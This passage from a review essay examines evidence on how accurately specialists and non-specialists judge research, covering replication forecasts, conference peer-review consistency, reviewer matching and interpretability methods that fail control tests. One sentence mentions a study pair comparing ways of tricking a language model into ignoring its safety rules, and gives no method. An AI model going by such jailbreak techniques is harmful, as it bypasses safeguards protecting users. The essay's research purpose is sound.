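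Marcoci and colleagues estimate that the true difference in average accuracy is no larger than 0.05. Their interval for individuals supports this, but their interval for groups doesn't, because it includes an advantage of up to 0.087 for the experienced groups. The analysis also treats hundreds of forecasts as separate observations, although they concern only 29 claims. The results are therefore informative about how similar people would do on the same claims, but much less so about how they would do on new ones.

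Twenty-nine claims are too few to measure differences in accuracy precisely. If two groups gave different verdicts on nine of the claims, the 95% interval for the difference in their accuracy would extend roughly 20 percentage points either way. The results make it unlikely that the experienced participants have a very large advantage, but they could still have an advantage of ten points, which would matter to any conference.

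Another team forecast the same claims with a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the price serves as a forecast. The final prices were right for 69% of the claims, compared with 76% for the starting prices, which the team had set from the original p-values alone. The difference is only two claims, so trading may not have made the forecasts worse, but it didn't improve on the p-values, which anyone can read.

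The experienced participants' forecasts correlated at 0.68 with the market's across all 100 claims, compared with 0.35 for the beginners'. This closer agreement did not make them more accurate on the claims with known outcomes. An organiser who judged competence by agreement with other informed people would have preferred the experienced group, but would have had little reason to expect better forecasts from it.

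### Specialists on their own subject

Benjamin and colleagues tested specialists. They asked 138 cancer researchers, who had published an average of 90 papers, to forecast replications of well-known experiments on tumours in mice. On average, the researchers gave the replications a 75% chance of finding a significant effect in the original direction. Results were available for five of the replications by the time of the analysis, and none had found such an effect.

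Benjamin and colleagues scored forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. The researchers who made the forecasts averaged 0.55 on significance. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, only 20% of their forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. The earlier formula gives the same figure for someone who knows nothing and says yes 80% of the time.

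A second group of 58 "novices" were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in programmes with cancer training, so they were far from laypeople. On the three studies that both groups assessed, the experts scored 0.43 and the novices 0.51, where a lower score is better. Both groups scored 0.25 when predicting whether the repeated effect would be at least as large as the original.

Knowing the exact topic didn't help. Experts scored 0.61 on the studies closest to their own publications and 0.52 on the others, although chance could explain the difference. Benjamin and colleagues had found some of these experts through their citations of the original paper, so those experts may already have believed its findings. That would fit Li's finding about NIH committee members and the applicants they had cited.

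Researchers whose work was cited more made better forecasts, while those who were more confident made worse ones. But every replication failed, so the scores measured only how pessimistic the researchers were. Someone who knew nothing about cancer could have scored perfectly by predicting failure every time. A fair test of whether experts can tell good studies from bad ones would have to include both kinds.

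The meaning of the failures is also disputed. Critics said the replicating laboratories had followed their plans too rigidly to deal with problems as they arose, and that two of the replications were uninterpretable. The forecasters may have been right about the biology but too hopeful that another laboratory could carry out a delicate procedure. AI methods that need a lot of tuning can raise the same doubt, because a failed replication may only mean that the second team tuned the method badly.

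The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope avoided the problem of uniform outcomes in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018) by asking about new results instead of replications. They asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard online workers would work at a dull typing task under 15 incentives and messages, and asked students and online workers to make the same predictions. The experts' predictions were closer to the actual results, but they ranked the 15 conditions no better than the non-experts did. Senior or frequently cited academics were no more accurate than the other experts.

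A funder choosing among competent proposals needs to rank them, so this is some of the best evidence that non-specialists could help. But the students and online workers could rely on everyday experience of what makes people work harder. They would have no comparable experience if asked to rank 15 ways of explaining a neural network.

### Forecasts at scale

Researchers can forecast much better than this under favourable conditions. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used the same elicitation procedure with 25 people who had applied for travel money to attend a conference on improving psychology. They worked in groups of five, saw each study's key statistics, and classified 84% of 25 claims correctly. Participants who gave a wider range of reasons were more accurate, and there was some evidence that statistical knowledge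 helped.

This is 23 points higher than Marcoci and colleagues' experienced participants scored individually. The claims came from published papers in major replication projects, whereas the pandemic preprints were hurried work on an unfamiliar situation. Some participants may also have heard how the replications turned out. Wintle and colleagues excluded ten claims that had received media attention and asked anyone confident of an outcome to stay out of the discussion, but participants could still have drawn on what they had read.

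SCORE's forecasts concerned papers with no known replication result, which largely removes that worry. Two teams made forecasts for 3,000 papers, one using surveys and a prediction market and the other using structured groups. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts with the results of 37 replications. The market team was right 73% of the time and the team using groups 68%, a difference of about two replications. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, but these are for whichever metric performed best.

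Both teams did equally well on a measure that ignores general optimism. For a random pair of one successful and one failed replication, their forecasts gave the successful one the higher probability about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is much better evidence that people can tell findings apart than either study of laypeople provides. However, the Center for Open Science calls these forecasts expert assessments, so they don't show whether laypeople could judge social science as well as informed people can.

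In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts were less accurate for classic experiments in social psychology and decision making. Market prices implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.69). For survey forecasts it was 0.26, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

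Automated forecasts are not yet a dependable substitute. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's automated systems couldn't separate the findings that replicated from those that didn't. In the last round of a public competition, only 8 of 15 teams beat a constant forecast of 50% (Tyner, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2026).

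### From people to networks

These studies covered social science and cancer research, not AI methods. A panel reviewing AI methods could still reproduce some of the conditions behind the better lay forecasts by giving its members a plain description of each paper and the strength of its evidence. A specialist with no stake in the result might write a paragraph on what the authors measured, what they compared it with, and how many test items and repeated runs they used. But the panel would then depend on that specialist, because lay readers are unlikely to notice that an important comparison is missing unless the specialist points it out.

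The panel could not so easily give its members a sense of what is plausible. Someone who reads that a sad film makes shoppers spend more can compare the claim with years of watching people, including themselves. Some AI evaluations allow similar reasoning. A person who uses a language model every day may have a fair idea whether its answers will get worse when the questions are reworded, though that experience can go out of date with the next model.

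Everyday experience is less helpful for judging the claim that a network recognises dogs by their ears. Laypeople know how people recognise dogs and may assume that a network does it the same way. They would then favour whichever explanation sounds most human, whether or not it is true. The online workers were optimistic about claims they found clear, which suggests that laypeople may also trust heat maps too much because the maps look easy to understand.

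A panel judging AI methods also lacks a reliable starting estimate. In social science, a forecaster who knows nothing about a particular study can start from SCORE's finding that about half of such claims replicate. SCORE's journals ranged from criminology to sociology but did not include computer science, so the same figure may not apply to heat maps or benchmarks.

Someone who predicts replications perfectly might still be a poor judge of interpretability methods. If a heat-map method only picks out outlines, it will highlight the dog again in new photographs. A prediction that the result will replicate would then be correct, even though the conclusion about the network is wrong.

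Forecasts would better test people's judgment if they concerned a result that should occur only if the explanation is correct. For example, if the network relies on ears to recognize dogs, it should make more mistakes when a fence hides a dog's ears than when it hides an equally large part of the body. Specialists and non-specialists could both predict the size of that difference before the test, and their scores would depend on how well they had judged the explanation.

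## How well do newcomers and specialists judge AI research?

Specialists might do well on a test like that, or no better than anyone else. Either way, a non-specialist panel has to match their score. If specialists often disagree or guess wrong, a panel could make many mistakes and still judge as well as the people it would replace.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Each committee assigned each paper at least three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and the decision. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment as the conference's chairs, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Before they saw the results, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%.

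The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. In both years, the committees were made up of the conference's ordinary reviewers, some of them specialists and others AI researchers from other subfields. The figures therefore describe normal AI reviewing rather than specialists at their best.

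| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Differences expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The random baseline is easy to work out. If two committees each accept a share a of the papers by drawing lots, they will disagree about this share:

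2a(1 − a)

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees choosing papers at random at that rate would disagree on 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed 35% less often than chance in 2021 and 31% less often in 2014. Reviewing therefore doesn't seem to have become noisier as the conference grew, although the 2014 sample was small.

The apparent improvement may come from how the organisers counted withdrawn papers. The 2021 figures include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and the organisers counted these as rejected by both committees. Without them, the committees disagreed about 26.6% of the papers, which is again 31% less than the 38.7% expected by chance.

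Some of this disagreement is harmless. Area chairs in 2021 could mark decisions that might easily have gone the other way. If opposite decisions count as agreement whenever at least one was marked this way, the disagreement falls from 23% to 16%.

When the two committees disagreed on a paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed the area chairs and their seniors the other committee's reviews. They received comments on 99 of the 203 such papers. In 48% of the answers, respondents said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. Respondents stood by their own committee in 45% of the answers and thought the other committee was right in only 7%.

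Other splits are more worrying. In some, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. Beygelzimer and colleagues don't say how many of these cases there were. On 24 papers, the two committees also reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. An author who saw only one set of those reviews would have had no reason to think the decision was in doubt.

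The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 for a talk or other special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Two committees choosing at random would have had about one in common. These choices depend on how many people a paper might interest, so they are partly a matter of taste.

The same pattern appears when the acceptance threshold changes. If the conference had rejected every paper that its area chair considered a candidate for demotion, the committees would have disagreed only 25% less often than chance. If it had accepted the borderline rejections instead, they would still have disagreed 35% less often than chance. This result fits Boudreau's conclusion that peer review is better at filtering than at ranking, and it comes from AI papers, which his review may have under-represented.

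### How much of a score comes from the paper

To adjust for strict and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence divided each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + strictness of the reviewer + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The estimated variance, based on about 6,000 scores, was 1.28 for the papers, 0.24 for reviewer strictness and 1.27 for personal opinion. The ICC of a single reviewer is therefore 1.28 / 2.79, or 0.46, and rises to 0.50 after adjusting for strictness. Both are much higher than the 0.18 to 0.29 found among grant reviewers in Norway and Austria.

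The ICC of 0.50 for single reviewers is probably too high. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would give the average of three reviewers' scores a reliability of 0.75, so the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should correlate at about 0.75. They correlated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.50 and 0.55 as consistent, even though 0.50 is for single reviewers and 0.55 is for averages.

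Running the formula backwards from the correlation between committees gives an estimate for one reviewer:

0.55 / (3 − 2 × 0.55) ≈ 0.29

The 2021 correlation implies a reliability of about 0.32 if each paper had three reviewers, and a lower reliability if each had more. On this evidence, reviewers of AI papers are about as reliable as the more reliable groups of grant reviewers.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee agreed partly for reasons other than the paper's quality. They may have influenced one another, or the area chair may have picked people who think alike. Almost every paper had only one committee, so the model can't separate these shared opinions from the quality of the paper. Agreement within a panel, whether of specialists or non-specialists, can therefore be a poor guide to whether a second panel would reach the same judgment.

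A simulation by Cortes and Lawrence supports the same conclusion. With half of the variance in scores due to personal opinion, they expected a second committee to accept a little over 60% of the papers that the first accepted. The actual figure was about 50% in 2014, and they reasonably attributed the gap to the small sample. But the figure was 49% in 2021, when the sample was five times as large.

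Discussion barely increased agreement between the 2021 committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had discussed the papers. Some authors replied only to the committee that liked their paper better, which may have limited the increase, but this happened with just 50 papers.

Even co-authors disagree about the merit of their own papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a survey in which people who had submitted several papers together ranked them by scientific contribution. Co-authors disagreed about a third of the time, compared with the half expected if they had been guessing. Hardly anyone knows a paper's method better than its authors, so some disagreement about merit will remain however much the judges know.

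### What the scores had to do with later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. They put citations on a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' average score and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the scores were almost useless for predicting which of these papers would become influential.

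Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had since appeared at other conferences or in journals. For these papers, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers could recognise weak papers but not strong ones.

Range restriction accounts for part of that contrast, because accepted papers all have high scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the conference accepts the top-scoring quarter, and the link between score and citations is equally strong throughout, then a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is two standard errors below that, which is weak evidence that reviewers really were worse at telling good papers apart than weaker ones.

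Many of the untraced papers were probably weak and never published, and including them might have strengthened the correlation. However, the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Reviewers' answers to a separate question, about whether a paper might have a major impact, had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' stated confidence in their own review, for which the form asked how well they had understood the paper and the related literature. The two committees' average confidence scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.39, which suggests that confidence depends partly on the paper as well as on the reviewer.

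Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations. If so, an organiser who gives more weight to confident reviewers will partly reward clear writing. As in Li's study of the NIH, we can't tell from citations whether the confident reviewers were right. Wang and colleagues' online workers were also most optimistic about the claims they found clear, and those claims did not replicate more often.

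Since any committee will make mistakes, Cortes and Lawrence would rather committees made different ones, because a kind of paper that every committee misjudges in the same way never gets published. This is also a reason to worry about panels of specialists, if they all learned the same technique from the same few people.

### Students with little reviewing experience

Reviewers for ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, normally need a record of publishing and reviewing. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes another way to recruit reviewers, which the organisers tried in 2020. They invited students at five American universities to review one unpublished paper each as a trial. Of the 187 people who received a paper, 134 submitted a review.

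The organisers hid the reviewers' scores for the papers and judged only the written comments. For 14 of the 19 papers, the authors rated the reviews they had received, and the research team or an outside expert read them too. The 52 people whose reviews impressed everyone who read them became reviewers for the conference.

The 52 candidates chosen had much the same records as the full group of 134. Of those chosen, 77% had published something and 37% had reviewed before, compared with 72% and 36% of the full group. Only 12% of those chosen met ICML's usual requirements for volunteers, about the same share as in the full group. The selectors could not see these details. At least among students, a publication record did little to help find good reviewers. It might help more in a group that also included professors.

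ICML then had a senior researcher answer the newcomers' questions and gave them examples of how to lead a discussion. The organisers also asked them to correct common faults in their first drafts, such as criticising the authors instead of the paper. This help took about half as much work as one area chair's job.

Each newcomer was added to the usual reviewers for three papers. The senior researchers in charge of the papers then rated every review from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations), without knowing which reviewers were newcomers.

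| | Newcomers | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the review, from 1 to 3 | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Length of the review, in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Own expertise, self-rated from 1 to 4 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Confidence in the review, self-rated from 1 to 4 | 3.05 | 3.03 |
| Took part in the discussion of the paper | 68% | 58% |
| Match between reviewer and paper, from 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
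| Papers per reviewer | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The difference in quality is too large to be chance, and it was nearly as large when Stelmakh and colleagues compared the newcomers only with regular reviewers from the same five universities, who averaged 2.11. But the newcomers had two advantages, shown in the bottom two rows of the table, that may also explain it. They had fewer papers to review, which left more time for each. The organisers also assigned the newcomers' papers by hand, after the main assignment, so they could give almost every newcomer a paper that he or she had asked for, and people write better reviews of papers they know something about. The experiment can't separate these advantages from the effect of the selection or the mentoring.

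Enthusiasm for a new task may also have helped the newcomers. Stelmakh and colleagues report that, in an analysis of NeurIPS 2020, first-time reviewers for a big conference wrote better-rated reviews than those who had done it before. The difference was smaller than at ICML, so enthusiasm probably doesn't fully explain the ICML result.

The ratings also don't measure accuracy. ICML didn't define quality, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn that busy senior researchers may have judged reviews by their length. The newcomers' reviews were two-thirds longer. The trial round gives a little evidence about accuracy, because the authors there knew their own papers well. Several said that the students had found errors or important typos, but others received reviews with serious factual mistakes. Nobody checked whether the newcomers' objections at the conference itself were correct.

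The experiment is good evidence that people with little or no reviewing record can write useful reviews if someone selects them based on their work and finds them suitable papers. But these reviewers may already have been familiar with the techniques. Most were studying machine learning, and they rated their own expertise only slightly lower than the regular reviewers rated theirs. A statistician or an official would be much less familiar with the techniques.

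The table shows that newcomers rated their own expertise slightly lower than the other reviewers rated theirs, but were just as confident in their verdicts. Their confidence may be reasonable, since they seem to have put more work into each review, but reviewers who knew less and didn't notice what they were missing would also give these ratings.

### How conferences decide who is a specialist

A conference with thousands of papers uses software to match them to reviewers, because its chairs can't be asked who knows which technique. The software compares the text of each submission with the reviewer's own papers and produces a similarity score. One widely used program, the Toronto Paper Matching System, looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, so "saliency" counts for more than "network". This is close to the keyword comparison in the medical-school grant experiment. Newer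 programs use neural networks trained to identify related papers, often from citations. Reviewers can then correct the result by bidding for papers they want to read.

In *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) tested how well programs predict a reviewer's expertise on a paper. They asked 58 computer scientists to list papers they had read in the past year and rate how qualified they were to review each, from 1 (not qualified) to 5 (able to judge every aspect). They then gave several programs pairs of papers from the same person's list and checked whether each program gave the higher score to the paper that person felt more qualified to review.

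In the easy pairs, a person had rated themselves 4 or more on one paper and 2 or less on the other. The programs got between 12% and 30% of these wrong. In the hard pairs, both ratings were at least 4 but differed. The programs got 36% to 43% of these wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. The old word-matching program did about as well as the best neural network when it used the full text of papers instead of only abstracts.

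These error rates may be higher than those at an ordinary conference, because Stelmakh and colleagues had asked people to include papers that might fool the software. They gave the example of an information theorist, who studies the mathematics of communication, and a paper on how information spreads through social networks. The two subjects share vocabulary, but the theorist may not know how to judge the paper. In addition, about 40% of the participants worked at one university, Carnegie Mellon.

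*MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler mismatch. When a paper proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on instruction-following benchmarks, a benchmark specialist and an expert on training algorithms may get the same similarity score, although only the algorithm expert can judge the paper's main contribution. Likewise, a paper that applies a new heat-map method to X-rays could go to three reviewers who work on X-rays but have never made a heat map, and the conference would still record them as well matched.

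To avoid this, Yang and colleagues have an AI model list three to six kinds of expertise a paper calls for and mark one or two as essential. They use these lists to train a second, smaller model, which searches a reviewer's publications for evidence of each kind and labels the reviewer as suitable or not. They then train a third model on those labels to score large numbers of reviewers quickly.

In three tests that drew on two sets of human self-ratings, the resulting matcher put 18% to 25% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 28% to 34% for the Toronto program's method. Organisers also need to know whether a particular reviewer is good enough, which is harder to predict. The suitability model was right in 71.6% of 610 cases. The published error rates imply that about 42% of the reviewers in that test were suitable, so rejecting everyone would have been right 58% of the time. When the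 model rated a reviewer as suitable, it was wrong in 38% of cases.

All these studies treat reviewers' ratings of their own expertise as accurate. That is reasonable for telling familiar topics from unfamiliar ones, since people have usually read enough to know the difference. It is less safe for a technique with hidden difficulties, because people may feel qualified to judge it only because they have never run into them.

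The errors also affect how to read the other experiments. The ICML newcomers' higher matching scores, 0.88 against 0.77, come from the Toronto program. At any conference, an unknown share of the reviews labelled as expert comes from people the software matched to a paper's topic but not its method.

### Specialists predicting which method works

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared specialists' predictions with actual results, whereas the studies so far have compared reviewers with other reviewers, citations or their own self-ratings. They collected pairs of methods that a published paper had tested against each other, such as two ways of tricking a language model into ignoring its safety rules. The specialists read a description of each method, without any results, and predicted which had won on more benchmarks.

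Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned five to each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and the rest had read widely about it. They spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction. Each group's majority vote decided its predictions, and these were right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

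With so few pairs the margin of error is wide:

1.96 × √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45) ≈ 0.146

The specialists' true accuracy on pairs like these could therefore be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. This rules out 75% accuracy but not 60%, which would be useful to a funder.

Wen and colleagues also identified the most accurate person on each topic after seeing the results. Together, those five people were right 60% of the time, which Wen and colleagues treat as a ceiling on human performance. The 60% is not evidence of skill, because selecting people by their results inflates their accuracy. If five people each tossed coins to judge nine pairs, the most accurate of them would on average be right about 69% of the time.

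The specialists agreed with one another somewhat. On average, they sided with the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. The coin-toss figure is above 50% because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The six-point difference is unlikely to be chance. These specialists apparently shared some ideas about what makes a method work, but the ideas didn't help them pick the winner.

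The choice of pairs matters, as it did in the forecasts of replications. Wen and colleagues took the 45 pairs from a set of 1,585. They call these pairs a challenging subset in one place and a sample from five popular topics in another. If they chose pairs that were unusually close, specialists would do better on ordinary ones. The AI system they had trained for the task was right for 77% of the full set but only 64% of these 45. The pairs may therefore have been harder than average, though a gap of that size could also be chance.

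Mathematics seems to have misled the specialists. Wen and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which the more mathematically complex method had lost, and report that people often picked it as the winner. In Eriksson's experiment, a meaningless equation did not impress people with scientific training. The mathematics in Wen and colleagues' pairs presumably made sense, but following it doesn't tell a reader whether the method will work. Their result calls for some caution, because anyone who favours complex methods will do badly on pairs chosen this way and correspondingly well on the others.

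The task was closer to a funder's than to a conference reviewer's, since conference reviewers can see the results and usually spend much longer. But it was narrower than judging a proposal, because every method in the set had already appeared in a published paper. Ratings of whole proposals have a similar weakness. In 2025 Chenglei Si and colleagues reported that ratings of research ideas changed once other researchers had carried the ideas out, and a funder has to decide using the earlier ratings.

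Wen and colleagues' study did not include non-specialists. If specialists really are close to guessing when they predict which of two methods will score higher, outsiders can't do much worse, and a funder gains little by insisting on specialists for that decision. This reasoning doesn't extend to judging whether finished work is sound, because someone who can't make that prediction may still notice that the higher-scoring method was exposed to the test questions in advance.

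### What a direct comparison would need

None of these experiments asked non-specialists to rank papers on interpretability or evaluation methods. The NeurIPS committees mixed reviewers whose knowledge varied, the ICML newcomers were machine-learning students with well-chosen papers, and Wen and colleagues tested only people who knew the topic. We can therefore only infer how far an outsider would fall behind on a paper about heat maps.

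A conference could measure how replacing specialists affects the consistency of reviews by adding a third committee to the NeurIPS design. Two committees of specialists and one of AI researchers from other subfields would judge the same papers. If the outsiders disagreed with each specialist committee about as often as the specialist committees disagreed with each other, replacing specialists would reduce consistency only slightly. With 300 papers, the margin of error on each disagreement rate would be about five percentage points.

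The organisers would have to set a realistic target. If two committees' average scores have a correlation of 0.59, even a panel that knew exactly what those scores had in common would reach a correlation of only √0.59, or about 0.77, with either committee, because each committee's scores contain noise. Outsiders who reached 0.5 would be nearly as close to the specialists as other specialists are, even though that figure might look mediocre.

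If all three committees made the same mistake, such a test would still count it as agreement. To catch shared mistakes, the organisers would have to use some papers with errors they knew about, including errors that people tend to notice only after using the method themselves.

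## Which errors in interpretability research escape readers who do not know the method?

Interpretability researchers have documented several errors of this kind. In each case, specialists relied on a method before anyone ran a *control* that exposed the error. A control is a comparison case in which a sound method should find nothing. Most of these controls are easy to describe, but a reader who had never used the method might not have asked for them or known how to interpret the results.

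### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

Researchers call a heat map like the one of the dog a *saliency map*. The simplest kind shows the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where x is the picture and S is the network's score for "dog". A computer calculates it by working backwards from the score through the layers to the pixels. A variant called Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the way, and the result looks like a clean drawing of the animal.

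Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*) tested saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. A network learns by adjusting its weights, so one with random weights has learned nothing, and its map should differ from the trained network's. The gradient maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same in every network and set of pictures the researchers tested.

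They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. An edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network, produced strikingly similar pictures. Maps like these outline a dog because they follow the edges in the picture.

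Two other methods were harder to judge. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, the bird in their example was still visible in the maps. But almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, the maps stopped matching the originals on which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. The bird remained visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the input image. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value zero, so the map is blank there and shows the digit whatever the network has learned. Most outsiders could follow this explanation, but they could not tell from the finished map that it involved this multiplication.

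A careful outsider could probably have asked for a comparison with a random network, because the request requires only the idea that an explanation of a network should change when the network does. A psychologist used to comparison groups might well have thought of it. Specialists had nevertheless put some of these methods into wide use without running the test.

Researchers also disagree about what failing a sanity check proves. When a photograph contains one large object, an outline of that object can look much like a correct explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked clearly different from a random network's. Both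 Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this modified test.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) partly supports the original finding, because every method that left the gradients unmodified gave different output when the weights were randomized. But one of its results depended on how the experimenters chose the random numbers.

Guided Backpropagation's maps of ordinary photographs are poor evidence about what a network has learned, but the method may still be informative on other pictures. A panel that knew only that the method had "failed the sanity check" would miss this distinction.

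### Features in a network that has learned nothing

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list rarely has a recognisable meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set. It learns the features that let it rebuild the original list most accurately.

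The reader sees a catalogue of features with plain descriptions, such as "names of dog breeds". Because there are often tens of thousands of features, researchers have a language model write each description from passages in which the feature is active. To score a description, they mark words in other passages and ask a language model which markings fit it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

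In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In many settings, the autoencoders also rebuilt the activity of random networks about as well as that of trained ones. The scores fell close to chance only in another control, which gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

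A possible explanation is that a random network still responds to the word "dog" fairly consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "dog" and little else. A language model can then describe the feature accurately, but the description is about the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words each feature responded to. Features in later layers covered more words in the trained models, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas, but not in the random models.

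The problem seems to be worst in large language models. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random versions of their smaller models, and earlier research found one in a single-layer model. Another team found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

An outsider who knew about the heat maps could have asked for the same control here, but the result is harder to interpret. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still transforms its input, and that the autoencoder may be describing this simple process correctly. They conclude that high scores are insufficient evidence, not that autoencoders don't work. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites their paper under an earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The current title is a narrower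 claim about the scores, and an outsider who had read only the earlier title could easily have dismissed the whole method.

### A simpler method that works better

Features that do reflect training may still have little practical use. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. A linear probe multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a fitted weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The probes did better and took little compute, and the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

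Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result across many datasets. On average, classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, under each set of difficult conditions they tried. Earlier studies had reported successes, but Kantamneni and colleagues write that each examined a single example and that the studies varied in how rigorously they compared autoencoders with other methods.

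In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results repeatedly "tricked" them at first. They had wanted the autoencoders to win, but the autoencoders' advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong rival method. If specialists could make this mistake about their own experiments, reviewers who see only the finished comparison are likely to make it too.

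A test on a random network would not have exposed the problem, because the trained model does contain information about harmful intent and the autoencoder does extract some of it. An outsider can ask whether a simpler method does as well, and the authors may answer with a comparison that looks fair. But someone who has never fitted a probe can't easily tell whether the authors tuned the simpler method properly, which is Hullman's point about untuned baselines.

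### Editing one direction of a network's activity

Researchers often try to show that part of a network matters by changing it and seeing what happens. In *activation patching*, they run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activity of one part. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replace the same part's activity with the saved activity. If the model now answers "Paris", that part appears to carry the location.

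A finer version changes the activity in only one *direction*, which is one weighted combination of the part's numbers. A program called distributed alignment search can look for the direction with the greatest effect. The reader sees a controlled experiment that changes the model's answer as predicted, which is strong evidence in most sciences.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this evidence can mislead. Their simplest example is a network with three internal numbers. An input x produces (x, 0, x), and the output is

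0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output therefore equals x, which reaches it through the third number. The first number also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero.

An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher takes the run with input 1 and edits it to match the other run, but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The first number differs by 4 between the two runs, and the second is the same in both. The edit spreads this difference over both numbers, adding 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the edited direction carries the input, when it is carried by the third number, which the edit didn't change.

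Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In their test sentences, Mary and John go somewhere together, John gives something to someone, and the model has to name that person. The model uses the order of the names to find the right answer, Mary. Earlier researchers had concluded that one layer contributes almost nothing to this task, yet the search found a direction in that layer that seemed to carry the order of the names.

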